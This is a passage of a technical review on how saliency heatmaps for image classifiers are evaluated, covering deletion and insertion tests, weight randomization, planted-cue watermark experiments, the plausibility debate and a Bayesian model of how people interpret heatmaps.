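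If people do overlook heat on the background, their ratings would be a poor way to detect a spurious cue. In the 100-cell example, the map covers the object well, so raters might hardly object to the 30% of the heat outside it, even though that 30% includes all the heat on the region the classifier used.

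## Do heatmaps mark the evidence a classifier used?

A heatmap's score against an object mask depends on where the classifier's evidence lies and whether the map marks that evidence, both of which are unknown. A faithful map of the boat classifier that relies on water can score low, while a method that only traces outlines will mark the boat whatever the classifier relies on, so the score alone doesn't show whether a map is faithful. More careful masks would not help because, as *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out, the human knowledge behind such annotations is independent of the model.

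Judging maps by eye is no better, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued. The review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) records a warning that checking whether an explanation "looks reasonable" evaluates only the classifier's accuracy. The check may not even do that, because a sensible-looking map is a sign of a sensible classifier only if the map is faithful.

To separate the two unknowns, researchers have to change something and observe what happens. They have changed the image, the network's weights and the training data.

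### Deletion and insertion curves

Covering one patch of a photograph shows how much the classifier needs that patch. Deletion and insertion curves, which *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* credits Petsiuk and colleagues with popularizing, extend this idea to a whole map. For deletion, the researcher ranks the pixels from hottest to coldest, replaces the hottest batch with a neutral value, runs the classifier again and records the probability of the class. Repeating this until no original pixels remain gives a curve. If $I^{-s}$ is the image without the hottest share $s$ of its pixels, the score is the area under that curve:

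$$\text{Deletion} = \int_0^1 P_c(I^{-s})\,ds$$

A small area is good because it means the probability fell early. Insertion instead starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order. Here a large area is good because it means the probability recovered early.

Versions of the deletion and insertion tests differ in how they hide pixels. In the original version, as Shanklin and colleagues describe it, deletion sets pixels to zero, while insertion starts from a blurred image. *FRInGe* (2026) uses a blur for both, replacing each pixel with the average over a window about a tenth as wide as the image, or 23 pixels for a 224-pixel photograph.

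Both tests use only the order of the pixels, so a heatmap can score well even when most of its heat is in the wrong place. In the 100-cell image from the worked example on localization, the classifier relied on a 4-cell cue, and the heatmap ranked nine cells of the object ahead of it. Suppose the probability stays at 0.95 while any part of the cue is visible and falls to 0.10 when all of it is gone. Deleting cells in the heatmap's order removes the last cue cell at step 13, so the area under the probability curve is 0.13 × 0.95 + 0.87 × 0.10 = 0.21. A map that ranked the cue first would score 0.13, and a random order would score about 0.79 on average. The heatmap therefore scores almost as well as the ideal one, although 70% of its heat is on an object that the classifier ignores and a person looking at it would see the cue only faintly.

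Insertion separates the maps less in this example. The map restores its first cue cell at step 10 and scores 0.87, compared with 0.94 for the ideal order and about 0.78 for a random one. The classifier needs only one visible cue cell, and even a random order restores one fairly soon.

With real classifiers, the two tests can rank methods differently. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues applied both to ten methods on 180 brain scans. Their own method, which combines a coarse and a finer grid, came first on insertion with 0.847 but seventh on deletion with 0.510. The best deletion score, 0.442, went to HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM that keeps the gradient at each location instead of averaging it. They suggest that deleting pixels according to a finely structured map removes scattered pixels, which damages the image less than removing a solid patch of the same size. This may be right, and on everyday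 photographs their method came second on both tests. But the explanation is also convenient for them, and it implies that deletion scores depend partly on the shape of the highlighted area as well as its location.

Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, found a similar split for segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel. A method that masks one grid cell at a time and measures the drop in probability did best on the deletion test. This is not very surprising, because the test uses nearly the same operation to grade the map. The segmentation counterpart of Grad-CAM did best on the insertion test, which the researchers think favours broad maps.

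*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) notes that the curves from both tests show whether the marked pixels control the output along one sequence of altered images. Even good scores don't show that the classifier processes those images the way it processed the original. A few restored pixels might be enough to produce "boat" through computations that played no part in the first prediction.

### When altered images are unlike the training data

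The most common objection to these tests is that a photograph with a grey hole is unlike the images the classifier was trained on. If removing some pixels lowers the probability of "boat", those pixels may have been evidence for a boat, or the unfamiliar hole may have caused the drop. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues think the problem is worse for brain scans than for photographs, because the filler destroys local texture that is diagnostic.

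*Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) replaced 1.8% of the pixels at a time with those from a highly blurred version of the image, to keep the altered images closer to real ones. But blur removes only fine detail. Blurred harbour water is still blue, so the output of a classifier that relies on the colour would hardly change, and the test would wrongly count the water as unimportant.

Another reply is to compare two orders of deletion. The Decaying Degradation Score, which Dembinsky and colleagues used, removes pixels once from hottest to coldest and once from coldest to hottest. After each step $i$ of $n$, it records whether the classifier still gives its original answer, with $M_i$ for the first order and $L_i$ for the second:

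$$\text{DDS} = \sum_{i} w_i\,(L_i - M_i), \qquad w_i = \left(1-\frac{i-1}{n}\right)^3$$

Both orders alter the same number of pixels at each step, so damage unrelated to the pixels' content should largely cancel out. It doesn't cancel completely if one order removes a compact patch and the other removes scattered pixels. The cubed factor gives most of the weight to the early steps, when the image is still mostly intact. With 20 steps, the tenth has about a sixth of the weight of the first.

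Hooker and colleagues proposed a more drastic solution called ROAR. They delete the hottest pixels from the images, train a new classifier on the altered images and measure how far its accuracy falls. The holes are then no longer unfamiliar, because the new classifier was trained on images that contain them. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* reports that several attribution methods scored close to a random ranking of pixels. However, the retrained network is a different classifier from the one the maps explained, so a faithful map can fail the test. Suppose the original classifier relied on the water to the left of a pier, and the map marked it correctly. After deletion, a new network can learn to use the water on the right and stay just as accurate.

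Retraining also creates a new source of error when the filler is a fixed colour. If the deleted area has the outline of a boat, the new network can identify the boat from the shape of the hole. Later work found that fixed fillers can distort the results and introduced ROAD, which fills the gaps with content closer to real images. The mammogram study that replaced lesions with surrounding tissue applied the same idea.

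*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* lists further choices that affect the scores, including the size of the removed pieces and whether to track the predicted or the true class. For a misclassified photograph, it only makes sense to track the predicted class, because the map is supposed to explain the classifier's answer. No filler is neutral for every classifier, so a deletion score is more convincing when several fillers give similar scores.

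### Randomizing the weights

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues introduced a test that randomizes the network's weights while keeping the image the same. The researcher computes a map from the trained classifier, replaces the weights of its last layer with random numbers, and computes the map again. The researcher then works back towards the first layer, randomizing more of the network and recomputing the map each time. A classifier with random weights no longer bases its answers on meaningful evidence, so a map that explains what the network learned should change.

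Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ran this test on 60 brain scans with five random draws. They measured how well the rank order of the heat survived, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. These are the results after they randomized only the final classifying layer:

| Method | Correlation with the original map |
|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 1.00 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.68 |
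| XGrad-CAM | 0.49 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.33 |
| HiResCAM | 0.27 |
| PCG-CAM | 0.24 |

In a larger test on 859 scans from the same collection, Layer-CAM had the best pointing-game score of the eight existing methods, hitting the tumour in 31% of images compared with 20% for Grad-CAM. But its map hardly changed when the network could no longer tell one tumour from another. Its success at finding tumours is therefore weak evidence that it shows why the network chose a diagnosis.

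Eigen-CAM's perfect correlation follows from its definition. It takes the dominant pattern in the last feature maps and doesn't use the class score, so changing the layer that computes the score cannot affect it. Its map does depend on learned features, because the correlation dropped to 0.54 when Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues also randomized the later feature layers. Their conclusion that image structure, rather than what the model learned, largely determines both maps is therefore too strong for Eigen-CAM.

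Failing this test is more informative than passing it, because a method that produced different arbitrary noise for every set of weights would pass easily. The test also can't rank the methods that react to randomization. After Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues randomized deeper layers, most gradient methods had correlations between 0.26 and 0.36, and these varied more between random draws than between methods.

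### Planting a cue and checking that the classifier uses it

Experimenters can decide where the evidence should be by planting a cue. They usually add a mark that predicts the label to the training images, train a classifier and see whether the heatmap highlights the mark. This test also requires checking that the classifier uses the mark, a step that is easy to skip. The classifier may have ignored the mark because the object was easier to learn. In that case, a heatmap that doesn't highlight the mark is correct, but a benchmark that rewards highlighting it will penalize the heatmap.

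Only the classifier's behaviour can show whether it uses the cue. Dembinsky and colleagues built a dataset that makes this easy to check. They pasted clothing from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small product pictures, onto photographs and trained a network to classify the clothing into ten types. The planted cue was a coloured square in the corner, the kind of background, or a tint over the whole image. It matched the type of clothing in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images.

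They first tested each classifier on two sets of images, one where the cue matched the label as often as in training and one where the cue was random. As the link between cue and label in training became stronger, accuracy rose on the first set and fell on the second, as expected if the classifiers relied on the cue.

For the second check, they showed the classifier either the clothing alone on a plain background or the cue alone. The difference in accuracy shows which of them the classifier can work with:

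$$\Phi = A_{\text{clothing only}} - A_{\text{cue only}}$$

The classifier relied more on the square than on the clothing at all three cue strengths. With backgrounds and tints, it mostly relied on the clothing when the cue matched in 50% of images, and it relied more on the cue only when the link was very strong. At 50%, the background was informative, since chance would be 10%, but it would have been the wrong reference for grading heatmaps because the classifier relied mainly on the clothing.

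Images that contain only a cue are as unfamiliar to the classifier as images with grey holes, but that objection is weaker here. Although unfamiliar images could lower accuracy, their unfamiliarity can hardly explain why a network predicts the right item of clothing from a coloured square alone.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) added a control that most planted-cue studies lack by comparing classifiers for which the same mark had different meanings. If heatmaps show what a classifier has learned, they should differ between these classifiers even when the test image is the same.

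The researchers took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the dataset. In the confounded version, a pale translucent watermark appeared near the top of 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In the balanced version, it appeared on half of the pictures of each animal. The third version had no watermarks. The researchers trained small convolutional networks on each version, with five random starts for each of five data splits.

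They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a random dog image a higher "dog" score than a random cat image. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training images | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested on no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

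The first row shows that the confounded classifiers' performance collapsed when the watermark no longer predicted the class, which confirms that they used it. The balanced classifiers did about equally well on all three sets.

Clark and colleagues then made two copies of every test photograph, one with the watermark and one without, and computed heatmaps with five methods. Deconvolution traces activity in the network back to the pixels. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image, usually black, to the photograph, and Gradient SHAP averages over a similar procedure. LRP-ε and LRP-αβ pass the class score backwards through the network under different rules. For comparison, they also used two maps that involve no classifier: the output of a Laplace filter, which detects edges, and the photograph's brightness values.

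Their measure, the relative importance on the watermark (RIW), is the average heat on the watermark's pixels divided by the average over the whole image, the same kind of ratio as the one for brain tumours. The table gives the averages for cat photographs with a watermark. The last two columns use cats and dogs, with and without watermarks, and give the share of the variation in RIW (R²) explained by whether the test image has a watermark and whether the classifier came from the confounded or the balanced training set.

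| Method | Confounded | Balanced | No watermark in training | R², watermark present | R², link to class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| Laplace filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 0.39 | 0 |

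Much of the heat on the watermark was due to its presence in the image, and almost none to its link to the class. All five methods gave the watermark slightly more heat when it predicted the class, but they gave it the most heat when the classifier had never seen one in training. The edge detector, which does not use the classifier, produced values in the same range. Placing the watermark at random positions led to similar results.

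The figure of 0.03 somewhat understates the effect of training. Half of the images used to calculate it have no watermark, and the large difference between the two halves inflates the total variation. For watermarked images alone, the share is about 0.1 to 0.2, based on a rough calculation from the published averages and standard errors. That is still too small for a user to tell from one map whether the watermark predicted the class in training.

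Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the colour code reversed, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black. This left the pictures unchanged, and the classifiers performed as before. But Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark area less heat when the watermark was present than when it was absent, and Integrated Gradients did the same for two of the three kinds of classifier. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave it more. This makes sense for Integrated Gradients, which multiplies its result by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. With a baseline of zero, a pixel with a value close to zero gets little heat however much the classifier depends on it.

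In a second study with similar results, researchers trained networks to distinguish animals from vehicles and made half of the animal pictures darker and half of the vehicle pictures brighter. For four of the five methods, the heat on the lightness channel followed the brightness of the test image, whether or not lightness had predicted the class. The fifth, deconvolution, reacted to both changes only when they had been informative.

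### Informative in the data or used by the model

Clark and colleagues conclude that the visual salience of the test image, meaning its bright areas and sharp edges, affects these maps more than anything the classifier learned. That conclusion is limited partly because the researchers took the absolute value of every map, which discards its sign. The watermark should count fairly consistently in favour of "dog" in a confounded classifier but might count for or against it in a balanced one, so signed maps might have distinguished the two classifiers.

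They also didn't test Grad-CAM, which works on a coarse grid deep in the network where fine edges matter less, or LIME, which estimates what happens when a segment is removed. Either could have done better or worse, so the result applies only to five methods that trace scores back to individual pixels, with default settings and one type of network.

The most important objection is that a classifier can respond to a watermark it never saw in training. The performance of the networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on the confounded test set. Most of the dogs in that set carry the watermark, and the ranking got worse, so the watermark must have lowered the dogs' scores relative to the cats'. A faithful map may mark anything that changes the output, including this watermark.

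This objection depends on the difference between a feature being informative in the data and the model using it. A feature is informative if it helps to predict the label, and the model uses it if changing it changes the output. A classifier can ignore an informative background, as Dembinsky and colleagues' networks largely did at the weakest setting, and it can use a feature that is not informative.

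The balanced watermark may be an example of the latter. Suppose one pixel shows fur plus watermark, $x_1 = a + w$, and a neighbouring pixel shows only the watermark, $x_2 = w$. The watermark is equally common on cats and dogs, so $x_2$ alone contains no information about the animal. But the best way to recover the fur is to compute $x_1 - x_2$, which requires both pixels. Statisticians call a variable like $x_2$ a suppressor. A map that marks it is faithful, but it will mislead anyone who takes it as a sign of a shortcut. Clark and colleagues add that tests based on deletion give higher scores to methods that mark suppressors, because removing a suppressor changes the output.

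Their experiment directly tests whether heatmaps highlight regions in proportion to how informative they are about the class, and mostly they don't. It is less certain whether heat reflects how much a classifier used the watermark, because they didn't measure how much the watermark changed each photograph's score. Breaking the link between watermark and class lowered the confounded classifiers' AUROC by 13 points, while adding watermarks lowered the other classifiers' AUROC by at most 5. This suggests that the confounded classifiers relied more on the watermark, so if heat reflected use, their maps should probably have shown the most heat there, and they didn't. AUROC is only a rough guide to the watermark's influence on single images, but the pattern counts against defending these maps as faithful.

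In a well-known case, an LRP heatmap highlighted the copyright watermark that a horse classifier relied on, and people took this to show that such maps reveal shortcuts. But Clark and colleagues, using the same LRP settings, got the same kind of map from classifiers trained without watermarks. A highlighted watermark is therefore a reason to run a test, such as removing the watermark or moving it to images of the other class, but doesn't by itself show that the classifier learned a shortcut. Planted-cue benchmarks need the same caution, since a visually prominent cue will raise the score of any method that tends to highlight edges.

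### Training the map to match the object

If heatmaps tracked evidence closely, pushing the heat onto the object during training should push the classifier's reliance there too. Dembinsky and colleagues tested this by adding a second term to the usual training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{guidance}}$$

Two versions of the guidance term act on the map, which here is the input gradient. One penalizes heat outside the object mask, and the other rewards similarity between the map and the mask. Two other versions use the same masks to change the training images, which is called rationale-based data augmentation. One trains the network to classify the object on a plain background, and the other trains it to be undecided when the object is missing.

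The researchers then made the planted cues random and measured accuracy. Guidance on the map put up to 14 points more heat inside the mask but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Data augmentation raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, with smaller gains in heat on the object. These are best cases, because the researchers chose the strength $\lambda$ by the same accuracy. Almost all of augmentation's benefit came from showing the object on a plain background, which also made the networks rely more on the clothing. It worked best for squares and strongly linked backgrounds. Masking can't remove a tint, because the tint covers the object too.

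The changes also depended on how the researchers computed the maps. Heat moved onto the object most clearly in maps from the input gradient and closely related methods. It moved less, and less consistently, in maps from occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which remove parts of the image and measure how the output changes. If the network had shifted to relying on the object, these methods should have shown it too. The guidance seems to have changed the network's gradients more than its behaviour.

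In one case, the researchers combined all four guidance terms, using squares that matched the label 95% of the time. Accuracy with random squares improved, the network relied more on the clothing, and the heatmaps highlighted the clothing more. Yet the Decaying Degradation Score fell for all the attribution methods. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the heatmaps shifted towards the clothing more than the network's reliance did, so they looked better but described the network less accurately.

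The same experiment also shows that heatmaps can find a planted cue that a classifier really uses. Before any guidance, the degradation scores for the convolutional network were often high, especially for methods that remove parts of the image. The researchers note that such maps can be faithful because they mark the square that the network depends on. Given Clark and colleagues' experiment, however, some heatmaps would mark a conspicuous square even if the classifier did not use it.

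### Should plausibility count as a quality criterion?

Plausibility is nevertheless a popular criterion for evaluating attribution methods. In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) cite a survey of papers that proposed new explanation methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 papers that evaluated their methods quantitatively, 68 used plausibility, making it the most common of the twelve criteria. Jin and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using plausibility to evaluate or optimize explanations.

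They argue that people have carried over a habit from ordinary prediction tasks, where a human label is a reasonable standard for judging how a classifier labels a photograph. An explanation is supposed to describe the classifier's decision process, so the standard is that process, which a human explanation of the same photograph doesn't describe. Matching human explanations more closely may improve the classifier, but it doesn't make the explanation method better at revealing what the classifier does.

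They are also worried about convincing explanations of wrong answers, which they call misleading explanations. Suppose a classifier is right with probability $A$, a person working alone is right with probability $H$, and the person accepts the classifier's answer with probability $\alpha$. If the explanations are equally plausible for right and wrong answers, $\alpha$ is the same for both. In a simple version of their theorem, where the person is equally accurate on all cases, the accuracy of the team is

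$$\alpha A + (1-\alpha) H$$

This is a weighted average, so the team's accuracy can't exceed the higher of the two, which is 0.8 when $A = 0.8$ and $H = 0.7$. If the person instead accepts 95% of the right answers and only 50% of the wrong ones, accuracy rises to about 0.86. Plausibility is therefore useful when it varies with correctness, and making every explanation as plausible as possible removes that variation. Jin and colleagues would keep plausibility as an intermediate signal of correctness.

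At the other extreme, *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls plausibility "a necessary condition for all purposes of XAI" (explainable AI). That can't be right if plausibility means agreement with what people expect. A developer checking the boat classifier for errors most needs a map that marks the water, and this condition would rule that map out.

A better argument for plausibility is that explanations have to communicate, since one that nobody can understand is of little use, however faithful it is. *Unifying VXAI* includes plausibility because it helps people accept and interpret explanations. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) defines it as whether an explanation is meaningful to the user and so supports comprehension and uptake, and treats faithfulness separately. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability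 with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) considers both properties desirable.

Jin and colleagues accept that plausible features make an explanation easier to understand, but argue that people can understand an explanation without them. In their example, a classifier that distinguishes bees from flies relies on the flower under the insect. A heatmap that highlights only the flower puzzles people, but adding a line of text that describes the highlighted features lets them follow how the classifier reached "bee", even though the flower is a poor reason for that answer.

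Measuring plausibility as communication would also require different methods. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), which covers language models' explanations of their own answers, supports keeping plausibility as a criterion but argues against comparing each explanation with a single human one. It recommends allowing for several valid explanations and for the expertise of the person judging them. For example, a radiologist and a patient may need to be shown the same evidence in different ways.

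Much of the dispute comes from using one word for two requirements. The first is that a map should mark the region a person would have marked, and Jin and colleagues' objections are strongest against this requirement. The second is that a person should be able to tell what the map marks, which is all the communication argument supports. A map of the boat classifier with clear shading over the harbour and the caption "water" meets the second requirement, regardless of how much it overlaps with the boat's outline.

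## How do people draw conclusions from a heatmap?

A user who sees the caption "water" on a heatmap of the boat classifier knows what the map marks, but still has to work out what that means for the classifier's behaviour. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes a mathematical theory of this step. According to the theory, people start from the label they would give the picture themselves. They then compare the heatmap with the regions they would have marked to justify each possible label, and lean towards the label whose regions match best.

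### Belief projection

Yang and colleagues propose that people who know nothing else about a classifier start by expecting it to label images as they would themselves. They call this belief projection and base it on psychological research suggesting that we predict other people by simulating them, assume strangers share our preferences, and treat computers somewhat like people.

A heatmap then changes this expectation according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. For an image $x$, a heatmap $e$ and a class $c$,

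$$P(c\mid e,x)=\frac{p(e\mid c,x)\,P(c\mid x)}{\sum_{c'}p(e\mid c',x)\,P(c'\mid x)}$$

The prior $P(c\mid x)$ is the probability the person assigns, before seeing the map, to the classifier answering $c$. The likelihood $p(e\mid c,x)$ measures how readily the person would have given this map as their own explanation for $c$. The left-hand side is their revised belief about the classifier's answer.

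For the likelihood, Yang and colleagues borrowed a law that the psychologist Roger Shepard published in 1987. People apply what they know about one thing to another less and less as the two become less alike, and the decline is roughly exponential. If $e^P_c$ is the map that the person would draw for class $c$, then

$$p(e\mid c,x)=\lambda\exp\big[-\lambda\,(1-\mathrm{sim}(e,e^P_c))\big]$$

$$\mathrm{sim}(e,e^P_c)=\frac{\sum_i e_i\,e^P_{c,i}}{\sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (e^P_{c,i})^2}}$$

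where $i$ runs over the pixels. This measure, cosine similarity, is 1 if the two maps have the same pattern of heat and 0 if they don't overlap at all. The number $\lambda$ determines how quickly the likelihood falls as the maps diverge, and it is the theory's only free parameter.

With two classes $A$ and $B$, the factor $\lambda$ in front cancels and the rule becomes simpler:

$$\frac{P(A\mid e,x)}{P(B\mid e,x)}=\frac{P(A\mid x)}{P(B\mid x)}\times\exp\big[\lambda\,(\mathrm{sim}_A-\mathrm{sim}_B)\big]$$

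A heatmap therefore changes a person's mind only if it resembles one of the two drawings more than the other, so even a very odd map has no effect if it differs equally from both.

### An update with invented numbers

Suppose someone has to guess whether the boat classifier will label the harbour photograph "boat" or "harbour". The numbers in this example are invented, and the photograph has only three regions, each counted as one pixel, to keep the arithmetic short.

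| Region | Classifier's heatmap | Person's drawing for "boat" | Person's drawing for "harbour" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Water | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Pier | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

The heatmap's similarity is 0.38 to the "boat" drawing and 0.77 to the "harbour" drawing. With $\lambda=4$, the likelihoods are 0.341 and 1.567. (They are densities, so they can exceed 1.) If the person was 80% sure of "boat" before seeing the map, the new probability is

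$$\frac{0.341\times0.8}{0.341\times0.8+1.567\times0.2}=0.47$$

The classifier answers "boat", and the map correctly shows that it relies on the water. But the person ends up slightly favouring the wrong label, because they would have marked the water for a harbour. An unfaithful map identical to their "boat" drawing would have raised their probability for "boat" to 0.99.

### Testing the theory on 89 images

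Yang and colleagues tested the theory with 89 photographs, of which the classifier ResNet-50 had labelled 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. Participants guessed which of two labels the classifier had given each photograph. One label was always correct. The other was the classifier's answer if it had made a mistake, and otherwise a class it often confuses with the correct one. Excluding people who answered too quickly, 41 participants did this without heatmaps and 46 with them.

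To make the heatmaps, the researchers applied 1,000 random smooth masks to each photograph, one at a time, and ran the classifier on each masked copy. They averaged the masks, giving more weight to those that left the class probability high. A region is hot if the classifier tended to give the class a high probability when that region was visible.

A separate group of 65 people drew regions for the correct label, and another group of 72 drew them for the alternative. The average drawing for each label served as the map that people would expect, and the answers of the 41 people who saw no heatmaps served as the prior.

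When predicting the classifier's answer, those 41 people chose the correct label in 73% of trials, although the classifier had been right on only 34% of the images. Yang and colleagues see this as evidence of belief projection, since people find these photographs easy to label. The result would also fit a simpler explanation, that participants believed image classifiers are usually right. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because participants reported only the answer they expected from the classifier, not their own.

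The next table shows how often participants correctly predicted the classifier's answer. The paper calls this rate "fidelity", which is different from the faithfulness of a map.

| Classifier's answer | Without maps | With maps | Theory's prediction with maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (59 images) | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Right (30 images) | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

The maps helped people notice mistakes. When the classifier was wrong, its map often didn't fit the correct label, which led some participants to choose the other label. But even with the maps, participants predicted only 47% of the wrong answers, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. When the classifier was right, the maps gave no benefit. Participants' accuracy fell from 86% to 83%, which could easily be chance. The theory reproduces both results without any information about whether the classifier was right.

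Across the 89 images, the theory's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with participants' actual success rates. This is weaker support for the theory than it seems, because the prior comes from people who saw the same photographs and pairs of labels, so it would predict many of the answers even if heatmaps had no effect. The researchers also hadn't planned this analysis.

The theory also predicts responses more accurately than the prior alone, which is a better test of it. Adding the likelihood reduced the mean squared error by 0.014 on images not used to fit $\lambda$. The paper reports that maps changed the success rate by 8 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 17 across images. These figures imply a mean squared error of about 0.035 for the prior alone, so the likelihood removes roughly two fifths of it and reduces the typical error from about 19 percentage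 points to 15.

The form of the likelihood also seems to matter. Replacing cosine similarity with a sum of pixel differences made the predictions somewhat worse. Replacing the exponential with a curve that doesn't fall steadily made them about as bad as predictions that ignore the heatmap.

### When a faithful map misleads

On 33 of the 89 images, people who saw the map predicted the classifier's answer less often than people who didn't. Yang and colleagues attribute this to poor explanations. Some of the drops are probably due to chance, because with groups of 41 and 46 people, the difference on a single image has a standard error of up to about 11 percentage points.

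The theory suggests that other maps could have misled people even if they were good explanations. If a classifier reaches the correct label from evidence that people wouldn't use, as the boat classifier does, a faithful map looks wrong to them and makes them more likely to choose another label. The researchers didn't measure how faithful each map was, so we can't tell from the experiment how many of the 33 maps misled people this way.

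People can also make the opposite error and be reassured by a plausible map when they shouldn't be. In the invented example, if the classifier wrongly labelled the photograph "harbour" but its map marked the hull and sail, the viewer would be 99% sure that it had answered "boat". If the classifier did answer "boat" but relied on the water, the same map would lead the viewer to predict its answer correctly. The experiment would count this as a success, even though the viewer was wrong about the evidence the classifier used. Such reassurance might also make people accept wrong answers from the classifier or stop searching an image too early, but this experiment tested neither.

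The evidence for the theory comes from one classifier and one way of making heatmaps. Participants also chose between only two labels, which made the task easier than real use. Someone who noticed that a map didn't fit the correct label only had to choose the other one, whereas a developer would have to identify the wrong label from among the classifier's 1,000 labels. The formula allows any number of classes, but it needs a human drawing for each class on every image.

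The drawings are a further weakness, because the two groups had different instructions. Participants had to enclose the object for the correct label, but for the alternative label they had to enclose the regions they believed "the robot attended to". The theory therefore compares each heatmap with the object's region for one label and with people's guess at the regions the classifier used for the other. If people expect a classifier to use only a dog's face, an outline of the whole dog does not represent that expectation well.

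Averaging also hides differences between people. *Individual differences in explanation strategies for image classification* reports that some people look around widely when they explain an image's class and use more visual information in their explanations, while others concentrate on a smaller area. Yang and colleagues excluded participants whose drawings were far from the average. They loosened their planned cut-off, which would have removed 82% of one group, but the results were nearly the same with the stricter one. The theory still describes a typical viewer, and two people with different drawings could reach opposite conclusions from the same heatmap.

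### Colour and overlay

The theory treats a heatmap as a grid of numbers, but people see colours over a photograph. *See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) divides understanding an explanation into perception, comprehension and interpretation. With a heatmap, a person has to make out the coloured areas, know which colours stand for high values, and infer something about the classifier. Belief projection concerns the last step, but a bad display can cause errors in the first two.

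Labarta and colleagues showed 455 people, with and without visual impairments, heatmaps in one of three colour schemes. Two were common scales that run from blue to red, and the third, Cividis, was designed for people with colour vision deficiencies. Visually impaired participants did about as well as the others but were less confident. Cividis did not close this gap in confidence and sometimes widened it.

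This is weak evidence that colour doesn't affect accuracy, because hardly anyone could do the task. Average accuracy was 51.4%, although average confidence was 73%. Participants gave a positive answer in 69.6% of the cases where that was right and in 66.8% of the cases where it was wrong, so their answers were almost unrelated to the correct ones. A better colour scheme can't improve accuracy much if people don't know what to conclude from the map.

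A heatmap may be harder to use when its colours carry an extra meaning. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of user studies, describes an experiment on bone fractures in which participants were more accurate with ordinary heatmaps than with maps coloured red or blue depending on whether a fracture was present. The review found only two studies that varied the display but not the marked places, so this result needs more support.

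Most heatmaps are semi-transparent colours laid over the photograph. Yang, Folke, Shafto and two colleagues mention two problems with this in an earlier paper, *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching* (2021). The overlay's colours can interfere with those of the picture. Red heat on a red boat, for example, may be hard to see. Unimportant regions also stay visible and can attract attention. They instead blurred the photograph wherever the heat was low. Blurring adds no colours, but it makes it harder to see what the classifier ignored, which a developer looking for a spurious cue may also want to know.

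### The size and shape of the marked area

Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, studied how people decide whether a map matches an object. They computed Grad-CAM maps for ImageNet photographs and chose imperfect ones, because perfect matches are easy to judge. Each of the 90 participants saw only one type of display: a heatmap, contour lines, or a binary mask that shows only the area above a cut-off. For each of 60 maps, participants looked at nine versions with different display settings and selected all that captured the object well.

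People were more tolerant of maps that were too large than of maps that were too small. Zhao and colleagues called a map too large if it covered at least 75% of the object but at most 25% of the marked area lay on the object, and too small if the reverse was true. On average, participants accepted 3.59 of the nine versions for maps that were too large and 2.41 for maps that were too small. This agrees with Mohseni and colleagues' conclusion from ratings.

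Cosine similarity does not capture this preference. If an object covers 20 cells, a uniform map of 80 cells that includes the whole object and a uniform map of 5 cells inside it both have a similarity of 0.5 to the object's outline. People may also favour oversized maps when they guess a classifier's answer, in which case Yang and colleagues' formula would need a measure that penalizes missing areas more than extra ones. Zhao and colleagues did not test this, because they asked participants about the match with an object and not for predictions.

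The type of display made more difference as the match between map and object improved. When their IoU rose by 0.1, participants accepted about 0.8 more versions with heatmaps or contours, but only about 0.4 more with binary masks. Heatmaps and contours let people disregard faint heat at the edges, whereas a mask gives every marked pixel the same weight. Participants made similar judgements with contours and heatmaps, but contours took more mental effort.

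Participants also accepted fewer versions of a map when its heat was spread over the image at many different levels, especially if the map was too large. Compact maps with a clear contrast between hot and cold looked more convincing. Participants accepted slightly more maps for objects with complicated outlines than for those with simple ones, although the researchers had expected simple shapes to be easier to judge.

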